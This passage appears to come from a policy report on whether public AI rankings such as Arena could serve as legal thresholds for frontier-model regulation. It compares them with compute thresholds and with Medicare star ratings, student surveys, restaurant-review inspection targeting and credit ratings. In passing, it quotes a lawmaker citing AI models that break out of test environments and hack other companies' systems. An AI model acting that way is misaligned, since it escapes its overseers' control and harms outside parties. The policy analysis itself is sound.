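Both objections can be right. There is reason to lower the line because better training methods make a dangerous model possible with fewer operations, and reason to raise it because cheaper chips bring more ordinary companies above it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the regulator review the line at least every two years, but only to raise it.

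### What laws add to the compute threshold

The EU does not rely on compute alone. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used, or estimates of it from cost, time or energy
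- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model
- its number of registered end users

The annex does not name any benchmark, so the Commission could consider an Arena score among other evidence. A developer above the compute threshold can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

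Some American bills have added other tests. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* combined compute with a model's purpose. A later proposal from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal used compute alone, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act adds tiers based on a developer's finances over the previous three years. Each higher tier includes the duties of the ones below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

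| Law or bill | Compute threshold | What else counts | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Annex XIII criteria | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | State legislature |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | 10^26 | General-purpose, or designed for fields such as biology or cyber; open to US users | Congress, on the Commerce Secretary's recommendations |
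| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | 10^26 | Nothing further | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 10^26 | More duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and again above $5 billion and $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

Financial tests protect small companies, but they are even worse than compute at indicating what a model can do. A small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and stay below every financial threshold.

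### California's abandoned performance test

California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but also any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. This performance test addressed the efficiency problem, because it would still have applied to a model that reached the same performance with less computation.

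The bill no longer had the performance clause when the legislature passed it that August. It instead covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Start-ups had feared that the bill would cover them, and the cost test gave them a figure they could check in their own accounts. Under the original wording, they would have had to guess, before training, how well a model would score and how close a score had to be to count as similar.

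Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Later bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted such laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

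### The bills of December 2026

Three federal bills now go further. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would introduce licensing and require approval before an advanced model's release. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them.

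The definition of a covered model matters most under licensing, because a covered model cannot be sold without approval. The definition also has to work before a model's release, when the public has not yet voted on it. The July FRONTIER Act met that condition by counting operations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the November announcement of the SAFE AI Act, refers to "frontier" models without giving a number. Jacobs said that the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes", but a fixed number of operations adapts badly.

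The US government already has a less formal kind of licensing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress considers the administration's later go-ahead for a broad launch to be government approval in practice. Officials could learn about the models directly from OpenAI, without waiting for a public ranking.

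No legislature seems to have proposed Arena scores as a legal threshold. Besides the EU's benchmark criterion and California's abandoned clause, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing a capability index. It would let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", so CAISI would need to measure that growth. Arena scores would be a poor measure, because a 100-point rise means only that voters would prefer the new model to the old one 64% of the time, and some of that preference could come from longer answers.

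### Three possible rules

A law could use Arena in at least three ways. It could cover every model above a fixed score, every model in the top ten, or every model within 50 points of the leader. The table shows how four events would affect which models each rule covers, using 1,480 as the fixed score.

| Event | Score above 1,480 | Top ten | Within 50 points of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena adds 100 points to every score | More models covered | No change | No change |
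| Ten new models appear, 5 to 15 points above the old leader | Ten models added | All ten old models drop out | Old models more than 35 points behind the old leader drop out |
| One new model appears, 60 points above the old leader | One model added | The tenth model drops out | Every old model drops out |
| Existing models turn out to be able to help build weapons, and votes stay the same | No change | No change | No change |

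The last row holds for any cutoff because preference is a poor guide to danger. The other rows show faults specific to each rule.

Only the gaps between Arena scores are meaningful, so adding 100 points to every score would change no predicted vote. But if a law covered models above a fixed score, the addition could change which models it covers. With a threshold of 1,480, for example, the law would newly cover a model that had scored 1,450.

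Which models a law covers would also depend on which ranking it uses. On 18 November 2026, the highest score in Arena's text ranking was 1526. Six days later, the highest score in the version without style control was 1539. A threshold of 1530 would have covered no models in the first ranking and one in the second.

Lawmakers could give the number a meaning by naming a reference model. A threshold 100 points above that model's score would cover any model expected to win at least 64% of votes against the reference. This rule has an advantage over the other two, because an unchanged model would normally remain covered when competitors improved. But the reference would need fresh votes for as long as the law lasted. Arena has stopped showing many old models, and its mix of prompts changes, so a regulator might have to keep the reference model running itself. Voters would also need to notice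 further gains in ability. Once both models answer everyday questions well, votes depend more on style, and the score may stop rising with the skills that worry the regulator.

The law would also have to account for random error in the scores. If it covered only models whose whole 95% confidence interval lay above 1,480, a model measured at 1,490 would be covered with 20,000 votes, when the margin of error is about 5 points, but not with 1,000, when it is about 22. A developer could then avoid coverage by keeping its model's vote count low. Covering every model whose interval reached 1,480 would prevent this, but it would also cover more models whose true scores are below that line.

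A rule that covers the ten highest-ranked models needs no anchor, but it covers ten models however many are dangerous. It would impose extra duties on the developers of ten models even if all the leading models were harmless, and it would miss 30 dangerous models if there were 40. Separate entries for the same model at different reasoning settings could also fill several of the ten places. A company that already had to comply could push rivals' models out of the law's reach by listing more of its own.

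If a law covered only the top ten models, it would stop covering a model that a new release pushed down to 11th place, though people could still use that model to do the same harm. Developers would also get little notice of changes in coverage, since any release could change the top ten. By contrast, a new compute threshold under the July FRONTIER Act would have taken effect at least 180 days after publication.

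If a law covered every model within 50 points of the leader, the number of covered models could vary. In November, it would have covered at least the top 20 models in Arena's text ranking, because the 20th was 39 points behind the leader, or 49 with ties left out. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify how to count ties.

There is a reasonable argument for a line that moves with the leader, because unfamiliar dangers may appear first in the most capable models. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities also compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a model does not become less dangerous when another overtakes it. If a new model opened a 60-point lead, the law's duties would stop applying to every older model at once, including those that regulators had been watching most closely.

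### The reward for a low rank

Companies now compete to rank highly, but under any of these rules, a company that wanted to avoid regulation would gain from ranking lower. Most of the methods that raise a score could also lower it. For example, a developer could privately test 27 identical variants, each with 3,000 votes, and publish the lowest score, which would be about 13 points too low on average.

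A developer could also lower its model's score by making the model less pleasant to use. By Pasch's estimates, refusing 5% more prompts lowers the score by about 12 points. If length has about the same effect in both directions, making answers one standard deviation shorter would lower it by roughly 47. Users could undo the shortening by asking for more detail, so it would remove almost none of the model's ability to do harm.

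Rivals could also cast false votes to push a competitor's model above the threshold and subject it to extra duties.

The publicity that comes with a high rank would discourage these tactics. A company with the best model might accept regulation in order to be ranked first. But the difference in publicity between 10th and 11th place is small, and a developer near the cutoff could easily decide that avoiding the law's duties was worth more. The rankings would then be least trustworthy near the cutoff, where small differences in rank determine which models the law covers.

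Staying off the ranking would be even easier. Arena ranks only models that are available to the public or soon will be, so a company's internal models never appear. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test internal models too. Jacobs justified the bill partly by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and a model can do that before the public has used it. A specialised biology model that cannot hold a general conversation would also be missing from a ranking of chatbots.

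A law could require developers to submit every model to Arena. A private company that earns money from the developers it ranks would then help decide who has to follow the law. The requirement would also defeat the purpose of approval before release. Measuring the gap between a new model and the leader to within 10 points would take about 4,600 direct comparisons, so thousands of people might use the model before the regulator decided whether it needed a licence.

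### A high rank as a reason to look closer

Defenders of rankings could accept all of this and still propose that a high rank prompt an official review, which would decide on other evidence whether extra duties should apply to the model. A wrong rank would waste some of the regulator's time but would not settle the legal question.

A ranking would help most with models that the compute threshold misses. If a model trained with half the compute of the EU threshold reached Arena's top ten, the Commission would have a good reason to examine it. Officials can read the ranking for free, and it includes foreign and openly available models whose developers may never have contacted the regulator. Annex XIII already allows the Commission to weigh benchmarks when it considers a designation.

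Some of the alarms would be false. Before Arena introduced style control, a regulator might have spent time on GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, even though the presentation of their answers contributed a good deal to their high ranks.

Missed models are a more serious problem. Suppose that 56 public models fall below the compute threshold and six of them are dangerous. If the regulator reviewed models that ranked highly, and these included half the dangerous models and a tenth of the other 50, it would open eight reviews and find three dangerous models. Those reviews would be worthwhile, but the other three dangerous models would get no review unless something else drew attention to them. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real rates.

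Direct tests would usually be a better trigger than a ranking. A regulator with access to a model could check whether it helps with weapons or breaks into computers, which would also catch dangerous models that voters dislike. But testing takes staff and time, so a ranking could help the regulator decide which new models to test first. If the concern is cyberattacks, Arena's coding ranking would probably suit that purpose better than its general one.

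Even using a ranking to flag models for review would give developers some reason to rank low, since a review would take up their time and might lead to new duties. The regulator could weaken that incentive by not treating a low or missing rank as evidence of safety, and by testing a random sample of the models the ranking did not flag.

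## Medicare star ratings and hospital patient surveys

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities, already uses people's ratings to decide where public money goes. It adjusts hospitals' payments partly according to a patient survey, and it pays private insurers more if their plans earn at least four stars out of five. Insurers have repeatedly challenged the star ratings in court. An agency considering tying money to an AI ranking can learn from Medicare which safeguards it needed and where they failed.

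### How the hospital survey chooses its respondents

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, oversees the hospital survey, called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), the survey goes to a random sample of adults between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave hospital. All respondents answer the same core questions, although a hospital may add its own at the end.

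According to CMS's *2025 HCAHPS FAQs*, the survey covers medical, surgical and maternity patients, whoever insures them. Hospitals must survey patients in every month of the year and make several attempts to reach each one, by post, phone or web. A hospital therefore can't survey only in its quiet months, or stop once it has enough good reviews.

Most hospitals must also collect at least 300 completed surveys over four quarters. According to a federal filing on OMB.report, the only acceptable reason for falling short is having too few eligible patients. Hospitals therefore cannot avoid a rating by keeping their sample small, whereas an AI developer could on Arena.

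With only 300 responses, if 70% of patients gave the best possible answer to a question, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes gives a margin of about 3 points on a model's vote share. The hospital survey's advantage is that it goes to a random sample of the hospital's own patients. A hospital's admirers can't volunteer to take it, though the sample is still imperfect because some patients never reply.

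### Adjusting for different patients

Hospitals treat different mixes of patients, and some patients give higher ratings than others for the same care. CMS corrects for this with patient-mix adjustment, which estimates how each hospital would have scored if all hospitals had treated a similar mix of patients.

Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 80% of older patients and 60% of younger ones give the top rating. If 70% of the first hospital's patients are older, it scores 74%. If 30% of the second hospital's patients are older, it scores 66%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the patients' ages. Both hospitals score 70% when the scores are recalculated for an even mix of older and younger patients.

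The adjustment needs information about each respondent. An older version of the questionnaire had five items to collect it, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0166*. CMS adjusts separately for how patients took the survey, because people may answer a telephone interviewer differently from a paper form.

This correction matters less for Arena. Patients are not assigned to hospitals at random, but Arena assigns models to visitors at random, so two models ranked over the same period get similar voters. Those voters may still differ from the people a public body serves.

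Adjustment can also hide bad care. A hospital that treats many poorer patients deserves a correction if they give low ratings because they answer surveys differently, but the same correction would hide the worse treatment if that is why their ratings are low. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right. CMS says it adjusts only for characteristics beyond a hospital's control, but even when a patient's poverty is beyond its control, a hospital still controls how its staff treat poor patients.

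### How an insurer earns its stars

Medicare Advantage lets people receive their Medicare benefits through a private insurer. CMS rates each insurer's contract, which may cover several plans, from one to five stars in half-star steps. The latest ratings came out in October 2026. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026), a contract that includes drug coverage is rated on up to 43 measures. CMS uses thresholds called cut points to convert each measure into one to five stars, then takes a weighted average of those stars.

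Members' opinions make up only part of the star ratings. The 2026 ratings used 45 measures, according to a court opinion submitted to an appeals court on Humana's behalf (Kimberly, 2026, *Rule 28(j) supplemental authority in Humana v. HHS*). At least a dozen came from surveys of members about matters such as how quickly they got care. Others came from medical records, such as the share of women in a certain age range who had had a mammogram. In the 2027 ratings, CMS tripled the weight of two survey measures that track whether members' physical and mental health improved or held steady.

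CMS awards survey stars based on a contract's score and the score's statistical significance and reliability. To earn five stars, a contract must score at or above the 80th percentile and significantly higher than the national average, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The score must also either have reliability that is not low or be more than one standard error above the 80th percentile. Reliability is the share of the differences between contracts that is real rather than due to chance.

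For example, suppose the national average is 85 out of 100, the 80th percentile is 87 and a contract scores 88. If the standard error is 1 point, the score is three standard errors above the average, and the contract can earn five stars if its reliability is adequate. If the standard error is 2 points, the score is only 1.5 standard errors above the average, which is not significant, so the contract cannot earn five stars. A tender that gave marks to any AI model in the top ten would not test whether the model's score was significantly above the average.

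The survey cut points still depend on how other insurers perform. CMS sets them from the current year's spread of adjusted scores, according to its method as quoted by Baltimore Health Analytics, which advises insurers. An insurer can therefore lose a star without getting worse, just as an unchanged AI model can fall in a ranking. CMS also recalculates the cut points for other measures each year, and half of the 2027 thresholds became harder to reach (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Half of Medicare Advantage stars thresholds harder to reach in 2027*).

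### What four stars are worth

CMS sets a benchmark for each area, the most it will pay to cover an average member. An insurer that bids below the benchmark receives part of the difference as a rebate. The bonus for a rating of four stars or more raises the insurer's benchmark, which increases its rebate.

Suppose an insurer bids $900 a month per member against a benchmark of $1,000 and receives 65% of the difference, a rebate of $65. The bonus for a fourth star raises the benchmark to $1,050 and the rebate to $97.50, so the star is worth $390 a year per member.

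A tiny improvement can secure that money. CMS rounds the weighted average to the nearest half star, so a contract needs an average of 3.75 to reach four stars. Imagine that its measures have a total weight of 70 and that its weighted stars add up to 262, leaving aside CMS's other adjustments:

262/70 = 3.743, which rounds to 3.5 stars

263/70 = 3.757, which rounds to 4 stars

One more star on a single measure with a weight of 1 can lift a contract just below the cutoff to 4 stars and earn it a bonus. A contract whose overall score rose from 3.26 to 3.74 would improve more than thirty times as much, but it would stay at 3.5 stars and get no bonus.

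The insurer Clover, which had more than 150,000 members, claimed that getting 3.5 stars instead of 4 for 2026 had cost it about $120 million, according to Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars*. That is just under $800 per member.

Many insurers are close to this line. In the 2027 ratings, 164 contracts got 3.5 stars and 108 got exactly four, which is more than half of the 508 that CMS rated. The number with at least four stars fell from 229 in the 2026 ratings to 188, while the average rating, weighted by enrolment, fell only from 4.01 to 3.99. The 2026 figures include a recalculation that could only raise ratings. The 2027 ratings will determine bonuses in 2028.

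### A star lost over one phone call

The significance test protects insurers from small chance differences in survey scores, but not every measure has this protection. UnitedHealthcare lost a star because of one phone call, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas explained in *UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2024).

CMS tests whether insurers' call centres can help people who speak little English. In the disputed test, a French-speaking caller got through to an employee and briefly heard a voice before it cut off. The caller said "Hello?" in English, then waited in silence until the call centre ended the call after about eight minutes. CMS marked the call as unsuccessful, and that one failure lowered the call centre's rating on the measure from five stars to four. As a result, several UnitedHealthcare plans lost half a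 star from their overall ratings.

A rule this strict often punishes bad luck. If CMS made 50 test calls to a centre that handled 99% of calls properly, the centre would have a 39% chance of at least one failure. Similarly, first place on Arena has depended on as few as two votes.

The court ruled against CMS because it had broken its own guidelines, not because a single call was too little evidence. The guidelines required the caller to ask an introductory question once connected. This caller never asked it, so the call centre could not have failed to answer it. CMS argued that expecting someone to question a silent line was unreasonable, but the court replied that CMS had written the guidelines and was responsible for any absurd results.

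UnitedHealthcare complained that CMS had thrown out a failed test call to another insurer, Elevance, but the court found the two calls too different to compare. The court still held that CMS had ignored UnitedHealthcare's main objection, and ordered the agency to recalculate the ratings without the disputed call to UnitedHealthcare. CMS planned to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Medicare Agency to Appeal UnitedHealth 'Star Rating' Decision* (2025).

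The court also held that CMS had unlawfully handed over its judgment to private contractors without permission from Congress. The contractors had made the test calls and recommended how to score them, and CMS had adopted their reasoning almost word for word. An agency that copied Arena's ranking into an official decision might face a similar argument, although the argument is weaker now because the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court decision behind it in June 2025. A careful agency would still record its own reasons for accepting a private company's scores.

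### The Clover ruling and its consequences

Clover's case went further, because it attacked the measures themselves. In May 2026 a federal court in Georgia set aside 20 of those that CMS had used for Clover's 2026 rating. Crowell & Moring's *Clover Insurance v. HHS* (2026) explains the two grounds:

- Ten measures used data that Congress had not authorised for the ratings, including prescription records and call-centre tests.
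- CMS had adopted another ten, including survey measures of customer service and access to care, without the public consultation that the Medicare statute requires.

The judge considered the consultation necessary because the ratings were "a deciding principle in the payment amount". A Texas court had rejected a similar argument from Humana in 2025, on the grounds that the bonuses were not payments for services. Humana has appealed, and the government has appealed against the Clover ruling, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS appeals court decision behind 2026 MA star ratings recalculations*. The consultation rule is specific to Medicare, so it would not automatically apply to an AI ranking, but the judge's reasoning shows how a technical note about scoring can acquire legal force once money depends on it. Arena announces changes to its method in a changelog.

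When CMS recalculated Clover's rating, it rose from 3.5 stars to 4.5, half a star more than Clover had asked for, although the care its members had received was the same. The choice of measures changed the rating as much as a large difference in performance would have. The conversion of benchmark scores had a similar effect in South Korea's AI competition.

In June CMS also recalculated other insurers' ratings without the unauthorised types of data. It changed a rating only if the result was higher, according to Becker's *CMS recalculates MA star ratings payments in wake of Clover lawsuit*. CMS had earlier applied courts' reasoning to every plan after SCAN and Elevance won cases over their 2024 ratings, according to SCAN's *Amended Complaint* (2026).

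This time the correction led to more lawsuits, because CMS had used a different method for Clover than for everyone else. Elevance told a court that this had cost it $115 million (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Elevance sues CMS after Medicare Advantage stars recalculation*). Centene put its loss at $448 million (Romero, 2026, *Centene chases $448M over Star Rating rules a court already killed*). In October CVS became at least the fifth insurer to challenge its 2027 ratings, with $2 billion at stake (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CVS sues to prevent $2B Medicare Advantage star ratings hit*). By December, Healthcare Dive's *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026) described a flood of cases that threatened the whole system.

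Medicare can at least correct a mistake by raising one insurer's rating without changing its rivals', although taxpayers bear the cost. This is not possible in a tender with one winner or a competition for a fixed number of chips. If an agency discovers after the award that a ranking was wrong, it can compensate the loser only by paying twice or by taking the contract away from the winner.

### What patients can judge

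Patients can report whether a nurse explained a medicine clearly, but they usually cannot tell whether it was the right medicine. The star ratings account for this by combining survey answers with separate clinical measures, such as whether an insurer's members get their cancer screenings.

Even a question that patients can answer may encourage the wrong behaviour. The hospital survey used to ask how staff talked with patients about their pain. During the opioid crisis, critics worried that such questions pressured doctors to prescribe more painkillers. CMS removed them under a rule for 2019, according to a filing on OMB.report. A doctor who refused a dangerous prescription risked a lower rating, much as an AI model that refuses a harmful request tends to lose votes. CMS could address the worry by deleting a few questions, but Arena can't do the same for refusals because its voters give only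 one overall verdict.

In an April 2026 rule, CMS abandoned the Health Equity Index, a planned reward for insurers that served members with low incomes or disabilities well, and kept an older reward for consistently high performance. The rule also drops 13 measures. Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage* reports CMS's estimate that the changes will transfer about $18.5 billion to insurers over ten years, mostly because of these two decisions. Most of the changes will affect payments from 2029.

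The abandoned reward would have given insurers a reason to improve care for people they might otherwise neglect. Patient-mix adjustment cannot do this because it only removes a disadvantage from the score. The operators of an AI ranking could similarly give models credit for how well they serve people who write in a minority language or have little education, but only if the operators knew who the voters were.

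### Medicare's safeguards compared with Arena's

| | Medicare's hospital survey and star ratings | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The hospital survey uses a random sample of discharged patients | Self-selected voters |
| Adjustment | Differences between patients or members, and the way patients took the hospital survey | Style of the answers and some biases in voting, but not voters' traits |
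| Minimum numbers | 300 completed surveys a year for most hospitals | 1,000 votes per model |
| Published method | Federal rules and technical notes | Published code and policies, which Arena can change by itself |
| Audit | CMS visits survey companies, traces records and checks data | Outsiders can rerun the calculation, but see only some of the votes |
| Appeal | Insurers can preview their star ratings, object to CMS and sue | A vendor could challenge an agency's use of a rank, but Arena itself is a private company |

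Blind voting gives Arena an advantage that Medicare's patient surveys cannot have, because patients know which hospital treated them and may have heard about its reputation for years.

Auditing matters for the hospital survey because CMS lets approved hospitals collect their own data, and a hospital could be tempted to leave out unhappy patients. CMS can trace the records behind a hospital's results, which outsiders cannot do with Arena's votes.

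The right to object before publication has been of limited use. Clover used the preview period to challenge several measures, but CMS dismissed its request as outside the scope of the preview, and Clover got its rating changed only by suing. An agency that uses an AI ranking could do better by showing bidders the scores it intends to use and answering their objections before it awards any marks.

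A procurement agency would also need a way to correct the scores. The Texas court could order CMS to recalculate UnitedHealthcare's ratings without the disputed call because CMS held the data and controlled the method. A procurement agency does not hold Arena's data or control its method, so it could not remove disputed votes without the company's help. The French state could remove such votes from compar:IA, which it runs.

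## Student surveys, restaurant reviews and credit ratings in official use

Officials elsewhere have relied on ratings with fewer safeguards than Medicare's. English students boycotted a national survey once its results could affect tuition fees. Online reviews seemed a promising way to direct hygiene inspectors to dirty restaurants, but they also reflected diners' prejudices. US financial rules gave legal force to private credit ratings, which failed badly in 2008.

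### The student boycott

The National Student Survey (NSS) asks final-year undergraduates across the UK about their courses. In 2017 the government used it in the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF), which rated universities Gold, Silver or Bronze. Three of the TEF's six main measures came from the survey's questions on teaching, academic support, and assessment and feedback.

According to the Education Policy Institute, the government had announced that only universities in the TEF could raise their fees, and that later increases might depend on their ratings. The National Union of Students objected and called for a boycott of the survey, and about 25 students' unions joined. Times Higher Education's *National Student Survey 2017* (2017) reported that the response rate fell from 72% to 68%. Twelve universities had no overall results published because fewer than half of their students had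 replied.

The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, played down the damage in *Five myths about the NSS*. It noted that the twelve were among 530 universities and colleges, and that the boycott had very little effect on the TEF. But a boycott can also distort results that pass the 50% test. Suppose 700 of a university's 1,000 students would normally reply, and 560 of them are satisfied, for a score of 80%. If 100 of the 700 boycott the survey and half of those are dissatisfied, the score rises to 85%, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of students still reply.

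The government postponed the plan to let fees vary with ratings. In September 2017 it also halved the weight of each survey measure, as it explained in *Teaching Excellence Framework* (2017). Its stated reason was "a more balanced assessment", and it said the boycott had not affected the first results. For later rounds, it promised to exclude a university's 2017 survey results if the university's response rate over three years was too low.

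Assessors started from a provisional rating based on how many of a university's measures were significantly above or below the level expected for its students. The table shows how the new weights changed this rating.

| Results on the six measures | Provisional rating before | Provisional rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Above expectations on the three survey measures only | Gold | Silver |
| Below expectations on two survey measures only | Bronze | Silver |
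| Below expectations on the three survey measures only | Bronze | Bronze |

Good survey results alone were no longer enough for a provisional Gold, but bad ones could still lead to a provisional Bronze. Students who wanted to lower their university's rating therefore kept more influence over it than students who wanted to raise it.

A boycott would be harder to spot in an AI ranking than in the NSS, which has a list of eligible students and can therefore calculate a response rate. Arena and France's compar:IA have no such list, and their vote totals might hardly change if teachers or lawyers stopped voting.

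### Pressure to give good marks

Some university staff tried to raise their survey scores by influencing students. In 2008 a psychology lecturer at Kingston University urged students to inflate their answers to the National Student Survey, warning that employers would reject them if Kingston came bottom of the league tables (Newman, *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options*, 2008). The vice-chancellor expressed regret and called it an isolated incident (Kingston University, *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint*, 2008). Further allegations emerged in 2016, including that university staff had filled in responses themselves (Times Higher Education, *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability*, 2016).

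The Office for Students now investigates such complaints under a published procedure, which lets a university ask for a review of the outcome. The procedure can deal with a lecturer who tells students what to write, but not with students who decide for themselves to give favourable answers because their degrees are worth more if their university has a good name.

Most Arena voters have no such stake in a model's rank, although a developer's employees and people who have bet on the result do. Arena voters also have to choose between two answers, so they cannot give every model a high mark. An agency that asks its staff to rate a single model out of ten lacks that safeguard. Staff may overrate a mediocre model if they fear that a low score would leave them with no AI tool.

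### What the statisticians objected to

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, argued that the TEF awards concealed how uncertain they were. Its *Submission to the Independent Review of the TEF* (2019) gives the example of a student who picks a Silver course over a Bronze one without knowing that the two awards are statistically indistinguishable.

The Society also objected that the TEF ran a huge number of significance tests without allowing for their number. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an exactly average university has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm across six independent measures. AI vendors can benefit from the same effect by citing only their best category ranking. With 20 independent rankings to choose from, a vendor with an average model would have about a 40% chance of finding one in which the model seemed significantly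 better than average.

The Society doubted that the TEF measured teaching quality at all. It reported strong anecdotal evidence that universities were making courses easier to raise their survey scores. By contrast, the Office for Students pointed to a rise in satisfaction with assessment and feedback, from 64% in 2008 to 74% in 2016, after universities worked on complaints about it. Both accounts can be true, because a university can please students by returning essays sooner or by setting easier ones, and the score alone does not show which it did.

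### The survey's return to fee decisions

The link between ratings and fees is returning. Universities in England can raise fees with inflation for two years from September 2026, but later increases will depend on quality, according to International Business Times UK. The regulator has decided to rate "student experience" separately from outcomes such as employment. It had proposed to base the experience rating on more of the survey's questions and on written evidence from universities and students (Office for Students' *Consultation proposals*). Wonkhe's *You can't fix OfS' quality proposals without fixing the NSS* objected that a survey designed in 2004 would become the main evidence for rules written from 2018 onwards, with no attempt to match its questions to those rules.

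The stakes are also higher than in 2017. Under proposals from October 2026, a Silver or Gold rating could bring higher fees, while a university rated "Requires improvement" would have to cut its student numbers by 10% a year (McVitty, 2026, *OfS begins second round of consultation on future TEF quality assessments*). The consultation runs until 28 January 2027, and one of its questions is whether to apply these cuts automatically or case by case.

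Dickinson (2026), in *Who would dare to tell the truth about the TEF?*, imagines a student representative who has to write the students' evidence for a struggling university. Two years of intake cuts would reduce 100 places to 81, and the lost fees would lead to further cuts to the teaching that students had complained about. The representative therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and students filling in the survey would have the same reason.

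### Restaurant reviews and hygiene inspections

Diners have less reason to hide what they think of a restaurant, and they visit far more often than inspectors do. Researchers therefore tried using online reviews to decide where inspectors should go first. They estimated that a program trained on past violations and Yelp reviews could in theory make inspections about 40% more efficient than leaving the choice to inspectors. That figure does not show how much the reviews contributed, because the program also used the city's own records. It would be fairer to compare the program with a simple list of the restaurants with the most past violations.

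*Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) compared Yelp reviews with inspections in New York and found that the reviews were informative about hygiene problems that customers experience directly but gave little information about other problems. Restaurants that were more visible on review sites also committed fewer violations of the kinds that reviews reveal. AI developers have a similar incentive to fix the faults that voters notice, which leaves inspectors and regulators to look for the rest.

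Altenburger and Ho (2019) showed in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* that using consumer reviews to target inspections can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants.

A program can do this and still be efficient. In an invented example, a city has 200 Asian restaurants and 800 others, and 10% of each group are dirty. The program flags 70% of the dirty restaurants in both groups. But because diners are quicker to suspect an Asian restaurant, it also flags 20% of the clean Asian restaurants and only 10% of the other clean ones.

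| | Asian restaurants | Other restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty and flagged | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 |
| Clean and flagged | 36 of 180 | 72 of 720 |
| Share of flagged restaurants that are dirty | 28% | 44% |

Overall, 39% of the flagged restaurants are dirty, almost four times the rate random inspections would find. A department that looked only at that figure would call the program a success and miss that clean Asian restaurants are twice as likely as other clean restaurants to get an unnecessary visit.

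Bias in online data can also leave people unprotected. In Seattle and the surrounding county, using this data to target restaurant inspections would have shifted inspections away from minority and immigrant areas.

### How far statistical correction helped

Altenburger and Ho tested a correction that Pope and Sydnor had proposed in 2011. The program is trained on all the data, including each restaurant's cuisine, but when it makes predictions, it treats every restaurant as having the same average cuisine. This stops it from using other words as a stand-in for cuisine. If inspectors have cited Asian restaurants more often, for instance, a program trained without cuisine data may treat "dim sum" as a warning sign. A program trained with that data can attribute the difference to cuisine instead, and using the average cuisine then removes the difference from its predictions.

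The correction works poorly when the groups' reviews differ too much. If "dim sum" appears almost only in reviews of Asian restaurants, there are too few reviews of other restaurants to estimate reliably what the phrase indicates on its own. Altenburger and Ho found that this limits the method and that common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse.

The averaging also does not help if the complaints are biased. Suppose diners post two extra complaints about dirt per 100 reviews of Asian restaurants, and the program predicts half a violation more for each complaint. Its predictions for Asian restaurants are one violation too high. A program that used the actual cuisine could learn to subtract that violation, but the averaging subtracts the same amount for every restaurant, so predictions for Asian restaurants are again one violation too high relative to the others.

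Arena's style control depends on a similar comparison. It can separate the effect of length from a model's quality because most models' answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than their rivals'. If one model's answers were always three times as long, Arena would have to assume that length affected votes on that model in the same way as votes on other models.

Arena's blind voting guards against prejudice about a model's origin. Restaurant reviews lack that protection, but an inspector who visits a clean kitchen finds it clean even if its reviews are unfair. A model that loses votes unfairly has no such independent check unless an agency tests it. Ho and Altenburger urged departments to have universities check new tools for validity and blind spots.

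### How credit ratings became law

Credit ratings come from experts rather than consumers, but no other private rating has had such a large role in law. In the early 20th century, John Moody and his competitors began grading bonds by letter in manuals they sold to investors, as Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* recounts. The grades indicated how likely a borrower was to repay.

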